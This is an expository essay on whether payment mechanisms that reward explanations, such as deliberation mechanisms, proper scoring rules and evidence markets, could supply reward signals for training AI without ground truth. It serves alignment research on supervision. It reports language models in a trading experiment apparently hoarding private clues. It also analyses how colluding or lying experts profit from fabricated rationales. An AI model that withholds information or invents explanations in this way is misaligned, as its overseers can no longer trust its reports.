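# Paying for explanations: can rationale-elicitation mechanisms train AI systems without ground truth?

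## The question and the ideas it rests on

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grading procedure gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward signal, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. The model learns only from the reward signal in this phase, so the quality of the training is limited by how reliably high scores go to good answers.

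For some tasks the link is tight, because a program can compare the model's answer with the ground truth, meaning the actual answer or outcome. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, gives as examples a mathematical answer that matches the known result, a code patch that passes its tests and a search agent's answer that contains the right fact. The checker grades only the final result, so nobody has to show the model how to reach it. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists two drawbacks of such rewards: correct attempts may be rare on hard tasks, and a checker usually captures only a narrow notion of quality.

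Many important questions have no checker. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy as examples. Their experiments address a milder form of the problem, where experts can grade well but have time for only a few outputs. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task fuzzy when it lacks clear evaluation criteria. They note that some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, since people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they cannot specify how they know. They are concerned with a worse problem, fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that an expert's approval does not show that the answer is correct. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century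 physicists widely believed light travelled. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. It is harder to settle by experiment whether an advanced AI system is safe, because nobody can responsibly deploy the system where it could do serious harm just to see what happens.

In 2025 Srinivasan, Karger, Bakker and Chen described a payment scheme that may be relevant to this problem, although they designed it for forecasting. They call it a deliberation mechanism. A principal, the party that wants to know the answer and sets the payments, consults a series of experts. Each expert holds private information, meaning evidence the others may lack. Each reports a probability and a rationale, which takes effort to produce and explains what information the belief is based on. A supervisor reads the reports and states an updated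 belief. Once the outcome is known, the principal pays each expert according to how much that expert's report improved the supervisor's belief. They also sketch a self-resolving variant, in which the principal's own final belief replaces the outcome.

The paper's closing section lists, as an open question for future work, whether such mechanisms could provide "rewards/loss signals for AI alignment", "particularly the self-resolving variant which does not ...". If they could, developers could train a model on questions they have no answer key for, using a reward that favoured both honest beliefs and honest explanations.

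The 2025 work does not get far towards an answer, and does not claim to. It is theoretical, with definitions, theorems and numerical plots of what the model implies. It reports no experiments with people or language models, and names experimental validation as a natural next step. The self-resolving variant, which matters most for alignment, gets a single paragraph that relies on earlier results about prediction markets and has no theorem of its own. The suggestion is still worth taking seriously because the deliberation mechanism is designed to combine overlapping evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing proposals for supervising AI on hard questions, including debate between models, lack a good way to do this.

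### Paying for an honest probability

The scheme belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interest. A standard example is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when honesty is in each participant's interest, as it is here. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) applies this definition to language models that wager on predictions, where each player's expected net payout is highest when it reports its true belief. A stronger version, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, requires honesty to be the best strategy whatever the other players report.

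The basic tool for eliciting probabilities is the proper scoring rule, which sets a forecaster's payment so that its expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief. If every other report earns strictly less on average, the rule is strictly proper. Srinivasan, Karger, Bakker and Chen use the log score, which pays the forecaster the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. This logarithm is never positive, so the best possible score is zero, but the principal can add a constant without changing anyone's incentives.

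Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.7. The table shows what different reports would earn.

| Reported probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.632 |
| 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 0.8 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.639 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

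Changing the report from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score by about 0.25 if the event happens and lowers it by about 1.10 if it does not. The forecaster expects the gain seven times in ten and the loss three times in ten, so exaggerating lowers the expected score by about 0.154. An honest report maximizes the expected score for any belief *p*. The expected score of a report *q* is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope in *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which equals zero only at *q* = *p*.

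Many reasonable-looking payments fail this test. Suppose the principal paid the forecaster the probability it had put on the actual outcome. A forecaster with a belief of 0.7 would earn 0.58 on average by reporting honestly, 0.66 by reporting 0.9, and 0.70 by claiming complete certainty, so it should exaggerate as far as it can.

The right-or-wrong reward of ordinary training has a similar flaw, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as knowledge, and an admission of ignorance gets as little as a confident mistake. To fix this, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence along with each answer. They subtracted from the correctness reward the squared gap between that confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This penalty is the Brier score, which is also proper. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that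 require facts from two paragraphs, and sometimes removed one or both paragraphs to create uncertainty. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training (62.1% against 63.0%), but the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On question sets from outside the training data, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is a clear improvement but still a large error.

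A proper scoring rule can work as a reward signal, at least when the ground truth is available. The choice of rule matters more here than in forecasting, because a model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. Damani and colleagues show that adding the log score to a correctness reward can favour wrong answers. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right and the model honestly reports a confidence of 0.5. The expected reward is 0.5 for correctness minus 0.693 for the log score, or −0.193. A deliberately absurd answer given with a confidence of zero gets exactly 0, which is higher. A larger bonus for correctness only shifts the problem to less likely answers, because the log score has no lower bound. With the Brier score instead, the even-chance answer has an expected reward of 0.25 and the absurd one still gets 0.

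### Several experts in a row

A principal who consults many experts in turn does not want to pay one for repeating the previous expert's forecast. A market scoring rule avoids this by paying each expert the score of the new forecast minus the score of the previous one. If the current forecast is 0.5 and an expert moves it to 0.8, the expert receives 0.470 if the event happens and loses 0.916 if it does not. An expert who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to earn 0.193 from the move, and one who leaves the forecast at 0.5 earns nothing. An expert who reports only once still maximizes their expected payment by reporting honestly, because their report cannot change the score that is subtracted.

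The rule also limits how much the principal pays. When all the payments use the same scale, the intermediate scores cancel, so the principal owes only the last score minus the first. If the starting prediction is 0.5, the total is at most 0.693, however many experts take part.

When there are several experts, what one should report may depend on what the others do, so a theorem about honesty needs a notion of equilibrium. Srinivasan, Karger, Bakker and Chen use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which applies to games where players move in sequence and do not know everything the others know. It consists of a strategy for every player and a belief for every situation a player might face. Players update those beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and no player can expect to gain by changing only their own strategy.

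This guarantee is weaker than dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. If everyone expects everyone else to be honest, no one gains by deviating alone, but other equilibria may exist, and nothing prevents two experts from gaining by changing their strategies together. In the deliberation mechanism, the experts have only this weaker guarantee, while the supervisor has the stronger one. The principal scores each of the supervisor's stated beliefs with the log score, so the supervisor does best by reporting truthfully whatever the experts do.

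### Honest belief, honest explanation, correct answer

An expert who has no reason to lie can still be wrong. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it is the speaker's own best guess about them. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate to call offside. When they err and he repeats their call, he is honest but wrong. A second referee has perfect linesmen but thinks that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest but wrong, although he had all the information he needed.

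Neither definition covers explanations. Suppose the first referee correctly calls offside and believes his call, but says he saw it himself when he actually took the linesman's word for it. His answer is correct and honest, but his explanation is false. It also harms anyone who combines his report with the linesman's, because they will count one observation as two.

A right-or-wrong reward depends directly on whether the answer is correct. Friedl and colleagues suppose that an infallible video review rewards a referee for every correct call. His best policy is to give his honest best guess, though some guesses will still be wrong. The reward does not reveal how sure he was, since a referee who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure make the same call. A proper scoring rule does reveal a forecaster's confidence, but it cannot supply evidence the forecaster lacks, so the honest report may still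 be far from the truth.

Both payments depend on someone learning the outcome. In the self-resolving variant nobody does, and the experts have reason to predict the principal's final belief, which may be wrong. Paying for honesty also differs from training a model to be honest. Friedl and colleagues observe that mechanism design takes an agent's goals as given and arranges one situation so that honesty pays. Developers want a model that stays honest after training, when it receives no payment for its answers.

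Honest explanations are the hardest of the three to reward. Srinivasan, Karger, Bakker and Chen write in 2025 that no known mechanism gives people an incentive to explain their beliefs, which is a little too strong. The economist Robin Hanson had already outlined one in a blog post, *Markets that explain via markets to pick a best*. People submit explanations of a market's estimate, others bet on which submission will win, and a trusted judge compares two candidates, drawn at random with the market prices as the odds. The winner collects a prize. Hanson says he hasn't proved a theorem about the scheme, and a reader's comment under the post identifies its main weakness, which is that it searches for the explanation that most satisfies the judge, and this need not be the most accurate one. The claim that no mechanism exists is safer if it refers to mechanisms with a proof that honest explanation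 is an equilibrium.

Even that proof is weaker for explanations than for beliefs. In the basic version of the deliberation mechanism, an expert that misreports its belief strictly lowers its expected payment. But a false rationale that leads the supervisor to the same belief earns as much as the true one, so the expert has no financial reason to prefer either. The paper's remedy is to also pay each expert partly for the supervisor's later scores. A false rationale would then reduce the expert's payment, because later experts need the true one to work out which of their own information is new.

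## Why an explanation can tell more than a belief

Suppose two experts start from even odds and each report that an event has a probability of 73%. If they formed that view from the same document, the second report adds no information, and anyone pooling the two should stay at 73%. If they found separate evidence of equal strength, the pooled probability should be 88%. Because the reports are the same in both cases, a listener cannot tell which pooled probability is right until the experts explain what they read.

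The deliberation mechanism is based on a model of this problem from *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The paper contrasts its model with a tradition that began with Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, in which rational people can pool information just by telling one another their beliefs and updating. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) showed that this exchange recovers everything the group knows if the experts' information is conditionally independent, meaning that once you know the true answer, one expert's information doesn't help you predict another's. Two experts who read the same document break this condition, because any error in the document affects both of them.

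### Beliefs as sums of pieces

In the model, the question has a yes-or-no answer and each expert's evidence is a sum of independent pieces. A piece may belong to one expert or to several. An expert's belief depends only on the total, while its rationale lists the individual pieces. Writing the rationale teaches the expert nothing new, but it helps later experts, who can compare those pieces with their own.

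Evidence is easiest to measure in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 73% has 1 and 88% has 2. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so two separate reports of 73% combine to 88%.

The information per expert, τ (tau), is the average amount by which one expert's evidence moves the log odds towards the true answer. Experts vary around that average, and with τ = 1 about one in four has evidence that points towards the wrong answer. The overlap, ρ (rho), is the share of one expert's information that any given other expert also has.

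An expert's residual signal is the part of its information that no earlier expert had. For the first expert, this is all of its information. For the third, it is the expert's total information minus what it shares with the first and what it shares with the second, plus what all three share, because the two subtractions removed that part twice. A listener can calculate this only if all three have given rationales.

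How quickly new information runs out depends on how the experts' information overlaps, as well as on ρ. If ρ = 0.2 and all the experts read one common source, every expert after the first adds 0.8τ of new information, however many there are. If the third expert instead shares one piece with the first and a different piece with the second, it has less to add. The parameter α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly these additions shrink. The second expert's residual signal is worth (1 − ρ)τ on average, and each later one is worth (1 − ρ)^α times the one before. An α near 0 describes the common-source case. At α = 1 and ρ = 0.2, each expert after the first adds 20% less than the one before.

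### Pooling with and without rationales

Theorem 1 in *Tell Me Why* gives the best a listener can do with beliefs alone. The listener adds up the shifts in log odds that the experts' evidence implies and divides the sum by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where *n* is the number of experts. On average this moves the log odds towards the truth by

*n*τ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The division corrects for double counting on average, but it shrinks evidence that only one expert has by the same factor as evidence they all share. When two experts both report 73% and ρ is 0.2, the rule always gives 84%. This is too high if their confidence comes mostly from shared evidence, and too low if it comes mostly from separate evidence.

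With rationales, the listener can add up the residual signals and needs no discount. By Theorem 2, the average shift is then

τ × [1 + (1 − ρ) × (1 − (1 − ρ)^(α(*n* − 1))) / (1 − (1 − ρ)^α)].

By Theorem 3, the average shift is never smaller with rationales than with beliefs alone, and it is larger whenever there are two or more experts and ρ lies strictly between 0 and 1. A larger shift also makes the pooled belief more variable, so it does not guarantee that the belief is more accurate. Srinivasan and colleagues prove separately that the pooled belief's expected log score rises.

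With five experts and ρ = 0.2, the shift from beliefs alone is 5/1.8 = 2.78, in units of one expert's information. With rationales and α = 1, it is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.410 = 3.36, which is 21% more than from beliefs alone. At α = 0.5 it is 3.73, or 34% more. The principal would need nine experts to match the α = 1 total from beliefs alone, and twelve to match the α = 0.5 total.

| Number of experts | Beliefs alone | Rationales, α = 1 | Rationales, α = 0.5 |
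|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Limit as the number grows | 5.00 | 5.00 | 8.58 |

Beliefs alone can never yield more than 1/ρ units of information (5 here), because errors in the shared pieces affect many reports and do not average out. At α = 1 the experts together have only 5 units, so rationales reach the same limit with fewer experts. At α = 0.5 they have more, and eight experts with rationales yield 5.11 units, more than any number of experts could provide with beliefs alone.

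In *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, Dasaratha and He (2019) developed the mathematical technique that Srinivasan and colleagues adapted, and found a similar loss among rational people in social networks. People can become much less accurate with even a little confounding, which occurs when they observe several neighbours but not the earlier people whom those neighbours all observed.

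The advantage of rationales can be smaller than in the α = 1 column. If every overlapping piece belongs to exactly two experts, the five residual signals are worth 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. They total 3.0, only 8% above the total for beliefs alone. Srinivasan and colleagues mention this arrangement but leave it out of their formula because it cannot cleanly fit more than about 1/ρ experts.

Rationales add nothing at either extreme of ρ. At ρ = 0 the experts have no evidence in common, so a listener can add up their beliefs without counting anything twice. At ρ = 1 they all have the same evidence, so the first belief already conveys all of it.

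The result for ρ = 0 depends on the pieces of evidence being independent once the answer is fixed, but some evidence is informative only in combination. Suppose two people each see a different fair coin tossed, and the question is whether the coins match. Each believes 50%, and exchanging beliefs changes nothing, but if each says how their coin landed, they both know the answer. Explanations are valuable here even though the two people share no evidence, and the model does not cover such cases.

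### Testing the assumptions

The theorems assume that the listener knows ρ and can choose the right discount, which makes beliefs look more useful than they usually are in practice. Statisticians who combine real forecasts usually have to estimate it. They often extremize the average forecast (push it towards 0 or 1) because each forecaster lacks evidence that others have. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that this probably helps most when the forecasters' evidence overlaps little. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, often needs little or no extremizing. The right correction therefore depends on how much the evidence overlaps, which the listener can't see from the forecasts alone.

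Mistakes about the overlap can be serious. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) concludes that when experts exchange beliefs about a complex open problem without knowing how their information overlaps, the result may be almost arbitrary. A listener with full rationales avoids this problem because they can add up the residual signals without knowing ρ. Explanations may therefore be more valuable in practice than Theorem 3 implies.

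The other assumptions are less favourable to explanations. All the experts must have the same prior probability and know that the others do too. An expert that privately starts at 60% instead of 50% will report log odds about 0.4 higher than its evidence warrants, and listeners will mistake the difference for evidence.

The model also assumes that signals follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread whether the answer is yes or no. This keeps the formulas simple but poorly describes evidence such as a single document that settles the question. Every expert is also assumed to have the same amount of information, and every pair the same overlap, whereas on a real panel one member may know far more than the rest. These assumptions affect the figures in the table but not the direction of the result, because an ideal reasoner cannot expect a lower score from having more information.

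The assumption about rationales is the most doubtful one. In the mathematics, a rationale is defined only as something that reveals the pieces, but a written explanation may omit whatever its author finds obvious or cannot put into words. Its reader also has to recognise when two differently worded explanations describe the same source. Only experiments can show whether real explanations are close enough to the mathematical definition to be useful.

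### Evidence from language models and people

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, ran the experiment that most resembles the model. They took 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and collected up to 30 documents on each. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, all received the most relevant half of the documents, and the researchers divided the rest among them. Each copy made a forecast with a rationale, read what the others had written and forecast again. The combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.178, where lower is better. When the copies saw only one another's numerical forecasts, the score was 0.211, about the same as the 0.206 they scored without any exchange.

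This supports the claim that explanations convey something numbers do not, but another comparison fits the theoretical model less well. An ideal reasoner would do at least as well with all the documents as with summaries of some of them. But copies that received all the documents scored 0.193, worse than the 0.178 they scored with divided evidence. The difference may be noise, because the main model averaged 0.189 over three runs with divided evidence, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so 0.178 was better than its average. The advantage over numbers alone is larger and less likely to be noise.

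Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, also varied which models had which information. They gave 202 questions from a forecasting tournament to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then showed each model the others' forecasts and reasoning and let it revise its own forecast. When all three had the same background information, the log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) of the group's median forecast fell from 0.501 to 0.481, an improvement of about 4%. When each model had different facts, the average improvement was similar but varied too much to be statistically significant.

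If pooling evidence were the cause, the improvement should have been larger when the models had different facts. The experiment cannot settle this, because the background information did not measurably improve the models' forecasts, as Schneider and Schramm acknowledge. They also had no groups that saw only numbers, so the explanations may not have caused even the 4% improvement.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), groups of three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimated how many disks were in a jar, using 14 photographs. The average of a group's initial estimates had a squared error of 0.195 on a logarithmic scale. After the models conversed in short messages, the group's consensus had an error of 0.164. Seeing only the other models' estimates also helped, but less than conversation did. The same procedure improved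 forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup, where pooled consensus forecasts were more accurate than pooled independent ones in 31 of 44 events.

All the AI models saw the same photographs, so they had no separate documents to pool. They may have noticed different things in the pictures or corrected one another's mistakes. The overlap model leaves out corrections, because its experts never reason badly. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that groups of copies of one model gained nothing, and so did Schneider and Schramm. This is what one would expect if the copies shared the same blind spots. Diverse groups did not always beat a single model. Google's model by itself beat the mixed group's consensus on both the jars and the World Cup, although it was the weakest of the three at reviewing research papers.

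*Explanations* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments on people. Participants answered 15 questions about finance, such as whether actively managed funds earn more after fees than passive ones. They then learned another person's answer, sometimes with a recorded explanation, and could change their own. Seeing only the answer raised the share of correct responses from 55.4% to 59.5%, while also hearing the explanation raised it from 55.2% to 62.7%. In a further test, telling participants how confident the other person was produced no significant improvement over the answer alone. The explanations therefore conveyed something that stated confidence did not.

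Explanations helped only people who began with a wrong answer and heard a correct one. These people adopted the correct answer 55.8% of the time with an explanation and 42.8% without one. People who began with the right answer and heard a wrong one switched about 23% of the time with or without an explanation, so explanations did not protect them from error. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues write more cautiously that explanations "somewhat" improve average accuracy.

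Explanations of correct answers were richer, meaning more detailed and better organised, and Graeber and colleagues attribute about 60% of the difference between the two groups to this richness. But the speakers were more likely to earn a bonus when their listeners answered correctly, so they had good reason to help. Graeber and colleagues warn that the link between richness and truth may weaken or reverse when speakers have an incentive to persuade.

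## How the mechanism pays for explanations when the outcome becomes known

Srinivasan and colleagues designed the main version of the deliberation mechanism for questions whose answer eventually comes out. It runs as follows.

1. An expert arrives with private evidence, reads all the earlier reports and all the forecasts the supervisor has made so far, and forms a belief.
2. The expert decides whether to write a rationale, which takes effort worth *c*. It then reports its belief, with the rationale if it wrote one. It may lie about either.
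3. The supervisor reads the report, updates its own belief and states a forecast to the principal.
4. The next expert arrives, and the process repeats until the mechanism ends.
5. Once the outcome is known, the principal pays the experts and the supervisor.

Expert number *t* receives

*a*ₜ × (log score of the supervisor's forecast after the report − log score of the forecast before it).

The scale *a*ₜ converts points of log score into money, and the principal can choose a different one for each expert. The formula scores the supervisor's forecast, not the expert's own report, so an expert can earn money only by changing what the supervisor forecasts. The supervisor receives a separate payment at every step, equal to the log score of its current forecast minus the log score of the starting probability.

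### Why experts would keep their reasons to themselves

*Tell Me Why* proves that the supervisor does best to state its true belief at every step (Theorem 4) and that, if the experts are truthful, this belief always equals the latest expert's (Theorem 5). The latest expert has already combined its own evidence with everything in the earlier reports, and the supervisor has no evidence of its own that would justify a different belief.

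Suppose the starting probability is 0.5 and the first expert has evidence that raises its honest belief to 0.7. The supervisor moves to 0.7 as well. The log score rises by ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 if the event happens and falls by 0.511 if it does not, so the expert expects a gain of

0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082.

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. If the expert also explains its belief, the supervisor still moves to 0.7 and the expected gain is still 0.082, but the expert's net gain falls by *c*. So the expert does better not to explain, however small *c* is (Theorem 6). An explanation would help later experts tell which of their own evidence is new, but the first expert receives none of that benefit.

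Language models also seem to share little information when nobody pays them to. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave groups of three models private clues and let them trade in a market that paid them by a logarithmic market scoring rule. In some markets the models could also post public comments, which earned them nothing directly. The comments did not make the markets significantly more accurate, although there was room for improvement. In the hardest of the four settings, the median market gave the right answer a probability of only 0.5. In 99% of the markets, the models' public messages were on average shorter than their private notes, which Galanis treats as a sign that they were hoarding information.

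Message length is a crude measure, since private notes naturally contain more working. The motive for silence would also differ from the one in Theorem 6. The models traded repeatedly, so a trader that revealed a clue could lose a later profit, whereas an expert in the deliberation mechanism reports once and only saves effort by staying silent. It isn't clear that the models reasoned about later profits, since none of them revealed more at its final trade, when secrecy no longer had any benefit.

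### The commitment to ignore unexplained reports

The supervisor does benefit when the experts explain themselves. Theorem 7 shows that its expected score is then higher at every step after the first, as long as the experts' evidence overlaps partly but not completely. The theorem is stated for every step, but a single report has nothing to overlap with, so explanations make no difference at the first. The proof also shows that, as the pooled information grows, the expected log score rises at a rate equal to the average squared probability that the forecast still gives to the wrong answer. This rate is always positive, so more information always helps, but it shrinks as the forecast improves.

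With the earlier settings (τ = 1, ρ = 0.2, α = 1 and a starting probability of 0.5), five experts who report only beliefs raise the expected score by about 0.413 nats in total. If they also explain, the total increase is about 0.459 nats, or 11% more.

To get this benefit, the supervisor commits to repeating its previous forecast if a report comes without a rationale. The score then does not change and the expert earns nothing. If the report includes a rationale, the supervisor updates as usual. An expert therefore explains itself if its expected payment exceeds *c*. Theorem 8 states that, given this commitment and a large enough scale, it is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium for every expert to make the effort and report truthfully.

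The commitment requires the supervisor to act against its own interest. Suppose the first expert reports 0.7 without an explanation. The supervisor believes the report, and by Theorem 4 it would maximize its expected score by stating 0.7. If it keeps its commitment and repeats 0.5, its expected score is 0.082 lower. A supervisor free to break the commitment would do so, and an expert who foresaw this would go back to saving effort. Theorem 8 assumes that the commitment is credible and does not derive this from the supervisor's incentives.

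The principal could enforce the rule by refusing to pay for any report without a rationale, but the supervisor would still have to read the text to decide whether it is a rationale or padding. Software is a more natural solution because the principal can program it to follow the rule.

### How large the payment must be

Theorem 8 requires the scale *a*ₜ to be greater than *c* divided by the expected gain in score. In the running example the expected gain is 0.082, so the scale must exceed about 12*c*. At a scale of 15*c*, the expert receives 5.0*c* if the event happens and owes the principal 7.7*c* if it doesn't. It expects to receive 1.23*c*, which leaves 0.23*c* after the cost of explaining.

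Later experts usually have less to add, so the required scale rises quickly. If the second expert moves the forecast only from 0.7 to 0.75, its expected gain is 0.0062 nats, so the scale must exceed 162*c*.

The principal does not know in advance what evidence each expert will bring, so the theorem uses the average gain over all the evidence the expert might have. This average has no simple formula, but a computer can calculate it. For the settings above, the results are:

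| Expert | New information, in units of τ | Average gain in score (nats) | Minimum scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.201 | 5*c* |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.112 | 9*c* |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.069 | 14*c* |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.045 | 22*c* |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.031 | 32*c* |

The fifth expert has 41% as much new information as the first, but its average gain is only 15% as large. By the time it arrives, the forecast gives little probability to the wrong answer, so the same amount of evidence improves the score by less.

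Using the average is a problem because, in the mechanism as Srinivasan and colleagues describe it, experts decide whether to explain after they have seen their evidence, when they know roughly how far the forecast will move. Suppose the first expert's belief is 0.52. Its expected gain is 0.0008 nats, so at a scale of 5*c* it would spend *c* to earn 0.004*c*, and it will not explain. A larger scale makes such cases rarer but cannot eliminate them, because in the Gaussian model an expert's new evidence can be arbitrarily weak. Strictly speaking, the theorem's claim that every expert explains holds only if experts choose before they know what their evidence shows.

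This does little harm when the silent expert has nothing to add. It matters more when an expert has two strong new pieces of evidence that point in opposite directions. Reporting both would not move the forecast, so the expert has no reason to write. A later expert who holds only one of them will then push the forecast the wrong way, since nobody has mentioned the other.

### What rising scales cost the principal

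If every expert has the same scale, the intermediate scores cancel, so the experts' payments for a question that starts at 0.5 total at most 0.693 times that scale. If the scale rises from one expert to the next, the scores no longer cancel and this limit no longer applies.

Rising scales also make collusion profitable. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites a 2011 result by Chun and Shachter that paying each of several experts with a separate proper scoring rule invites them to collude. A market scoring rule with a constant scale removes one opportunity for this, because the forecast between two partners' reports has no effect on their combined payment. With unequal scales it does have an effect. If *S*₀, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scores of the starting forecast and of the forecasts after the first and second reports, two partners together receive

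*a*₂*S*₂ − *a*₁*S*₀ − (*a*₂ − *a*₁)*S*₁.

When *a*₂ is larger than *a*₁, this total goes up as *S*₁ gets worse, because the second partner gains more by correcting a bad forecast at the high scale than the first loses by making it at the low one. Suppose the first expert believes 0.7 but reports 0.99 with a made-up rationale, and privately tells the second expert what it knows. At the minimum scales in the table (5*c* and 9*c*), the pair expects about 3*c* more than it would get from honest reporting. A single expert taking part under two names could do the same. Theorem 8 does not rule this out, because it covers only deviations by one player at a time.

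The principal could prevent this trick by giving all five experts the highest scale, 32*c*. The total payment could then never exceed about 22*c*, but the expected total would rise from just over 5*c* at the separate minimum scales to about 15*c*, for the same information.

### Any explanation that fits the belief earns the same

The most important limit of Theorem 8 concerns the rationales themselves. The equilibrium is strictly truthful for beliefs but only weakly truthful for rationales, because a false rationale that fits the reported belief earns the same payment as the true one. (If a rationale contradicts the belief, the other participants ignore the report.)

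In the running example, suppose the first expert's belief of 0.7 comes entirely from a survey, and the second expert has seen only that survey. If the first expert cites the survey, the second recognises it and leaves the forecast at 0.7. If the first expert instead cites a confidential interview, the second will think the survey is evidence the first expert lacked, combine it with the interview and report 0.845, even though neither expert has any evidence beyond the survey.

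The first expert's payment is the same in both cases, because the principal calculates it from the move from 0.5 to 0.7. But the group's forecast of 0.845 is now overconfident. Given the real evidence, its expected score is 0.066 nats lower than that of a forecast of 0.7. The false explanation therefore removes about 80% of the 0.082 nats that the survey was worth, and the second expert loses money through no fault of its own.

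Indifference between true and false rationales may also be too optimistic. The model gives both the same cost *c*, but in practice it may be easier to invent a plausible story than to work out and write down the real reasons for a belief. If a false rationale costs even slightly less, the expert strictly prefers it.

As a repair, Srinivasan and colleagues propose paying experts a share of the supervisor's later log scores, which would penalize the lie about the interview. Suppose the first expert also receives *b* times the score of the forecast after the second report. Lying then lowers its expected payment by 0.066*b*. If both rationales take the same effort, any positive *b* makes honesty strictly better. If the lie saves effort worth *d*, *b* must be greater than about 15*d*.

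The paper describes this repair in one sentence, with no formula for the scale and no proof that the new equilibrium is strict. A proof would probably need extra conditions. The last expert has no successors whose scores could suffer, so the repair has no effect on it unless nobody knows who will be last. An expert can also misdescribe evidence that no later expert shares without affecting any later forecast. In the example, the lie about the interview is penalized only because the second expert has seen the survey. If experts rarely share evidence, the average penalty for a false rationale is small and *b* has to be large, which makes each expert's income depend heavily on how well later experts reason.

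### Paying for the evidence directly

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) also uses a logarithmic market scoring rule, but its scale, β (beta), falls as the quality of the publicly submitted evidence rises. A trader receives the new β times the log of its own forecast, minus the old β times the log of the previous forecast. Since the log of a probability is never positive, lowering β brings a negative score closer to zero, and the trader who lowered it keeps the difference.

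Suppose the market stands at 0.7 and a trader submits evidence that lowers β from 10 to 9 but leaves the forecast unchanged. The trader receives 0.357 if the event happens and 1.204 if it does not, so it gains either way. Evidence can therefore earn money without moving the forecast, unlike in the deliberation mechanism. The payments cancel exactly from one trader to the next even when the scale β changes, so the organiser's loss is capped and two traders working together gain nothing by ruining the forecast.

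Hossain and colleagues prove that traders strictly prefer to submit all their evidence when the outcome will become known. This result is stronger than the weak truthfulness of Theorem 8, but it also needs stronger assumptions: traders already have their evidence, can share it at no cost, and can withhold pieces of it but not alter or fabricate them. These assumptions exclude lies like the confidential interview in the example above.

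In practice, the mechanism needs a way to detect fabricated evidence. For questions with a known outcome, Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring quality by how far new evidence shifts the belief of a language model judge. They expect that false or repeated evidence won't shift a competent judge's belief, and acknowledge that the judge is a central point of failure. The measure also depends on whether traders submit their evidence separately or together. If one piece moves the judge's belief from 0.5 to 0.7 and another moves it back, they count for a total of 0.17 nats of quality when submitted separately and nothing when submitted together.

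### Other ways to arrange the roles

In the simplest variant that Srinivasan and colleagues describe, the principal is also the supervisor and reads every rationale itself. The principal must then commit both to ignoring unexplained reports and to recording its own beliefs truthfully. The second commitment is necessary because the belief it records determines what it pays. If the first expert persuades it that the probability is 0.7 and it records 0.6, the expert's expected payment falls by about a quarter. A separate supervisor has no such incentive to misreport, since it does not pay the experts.

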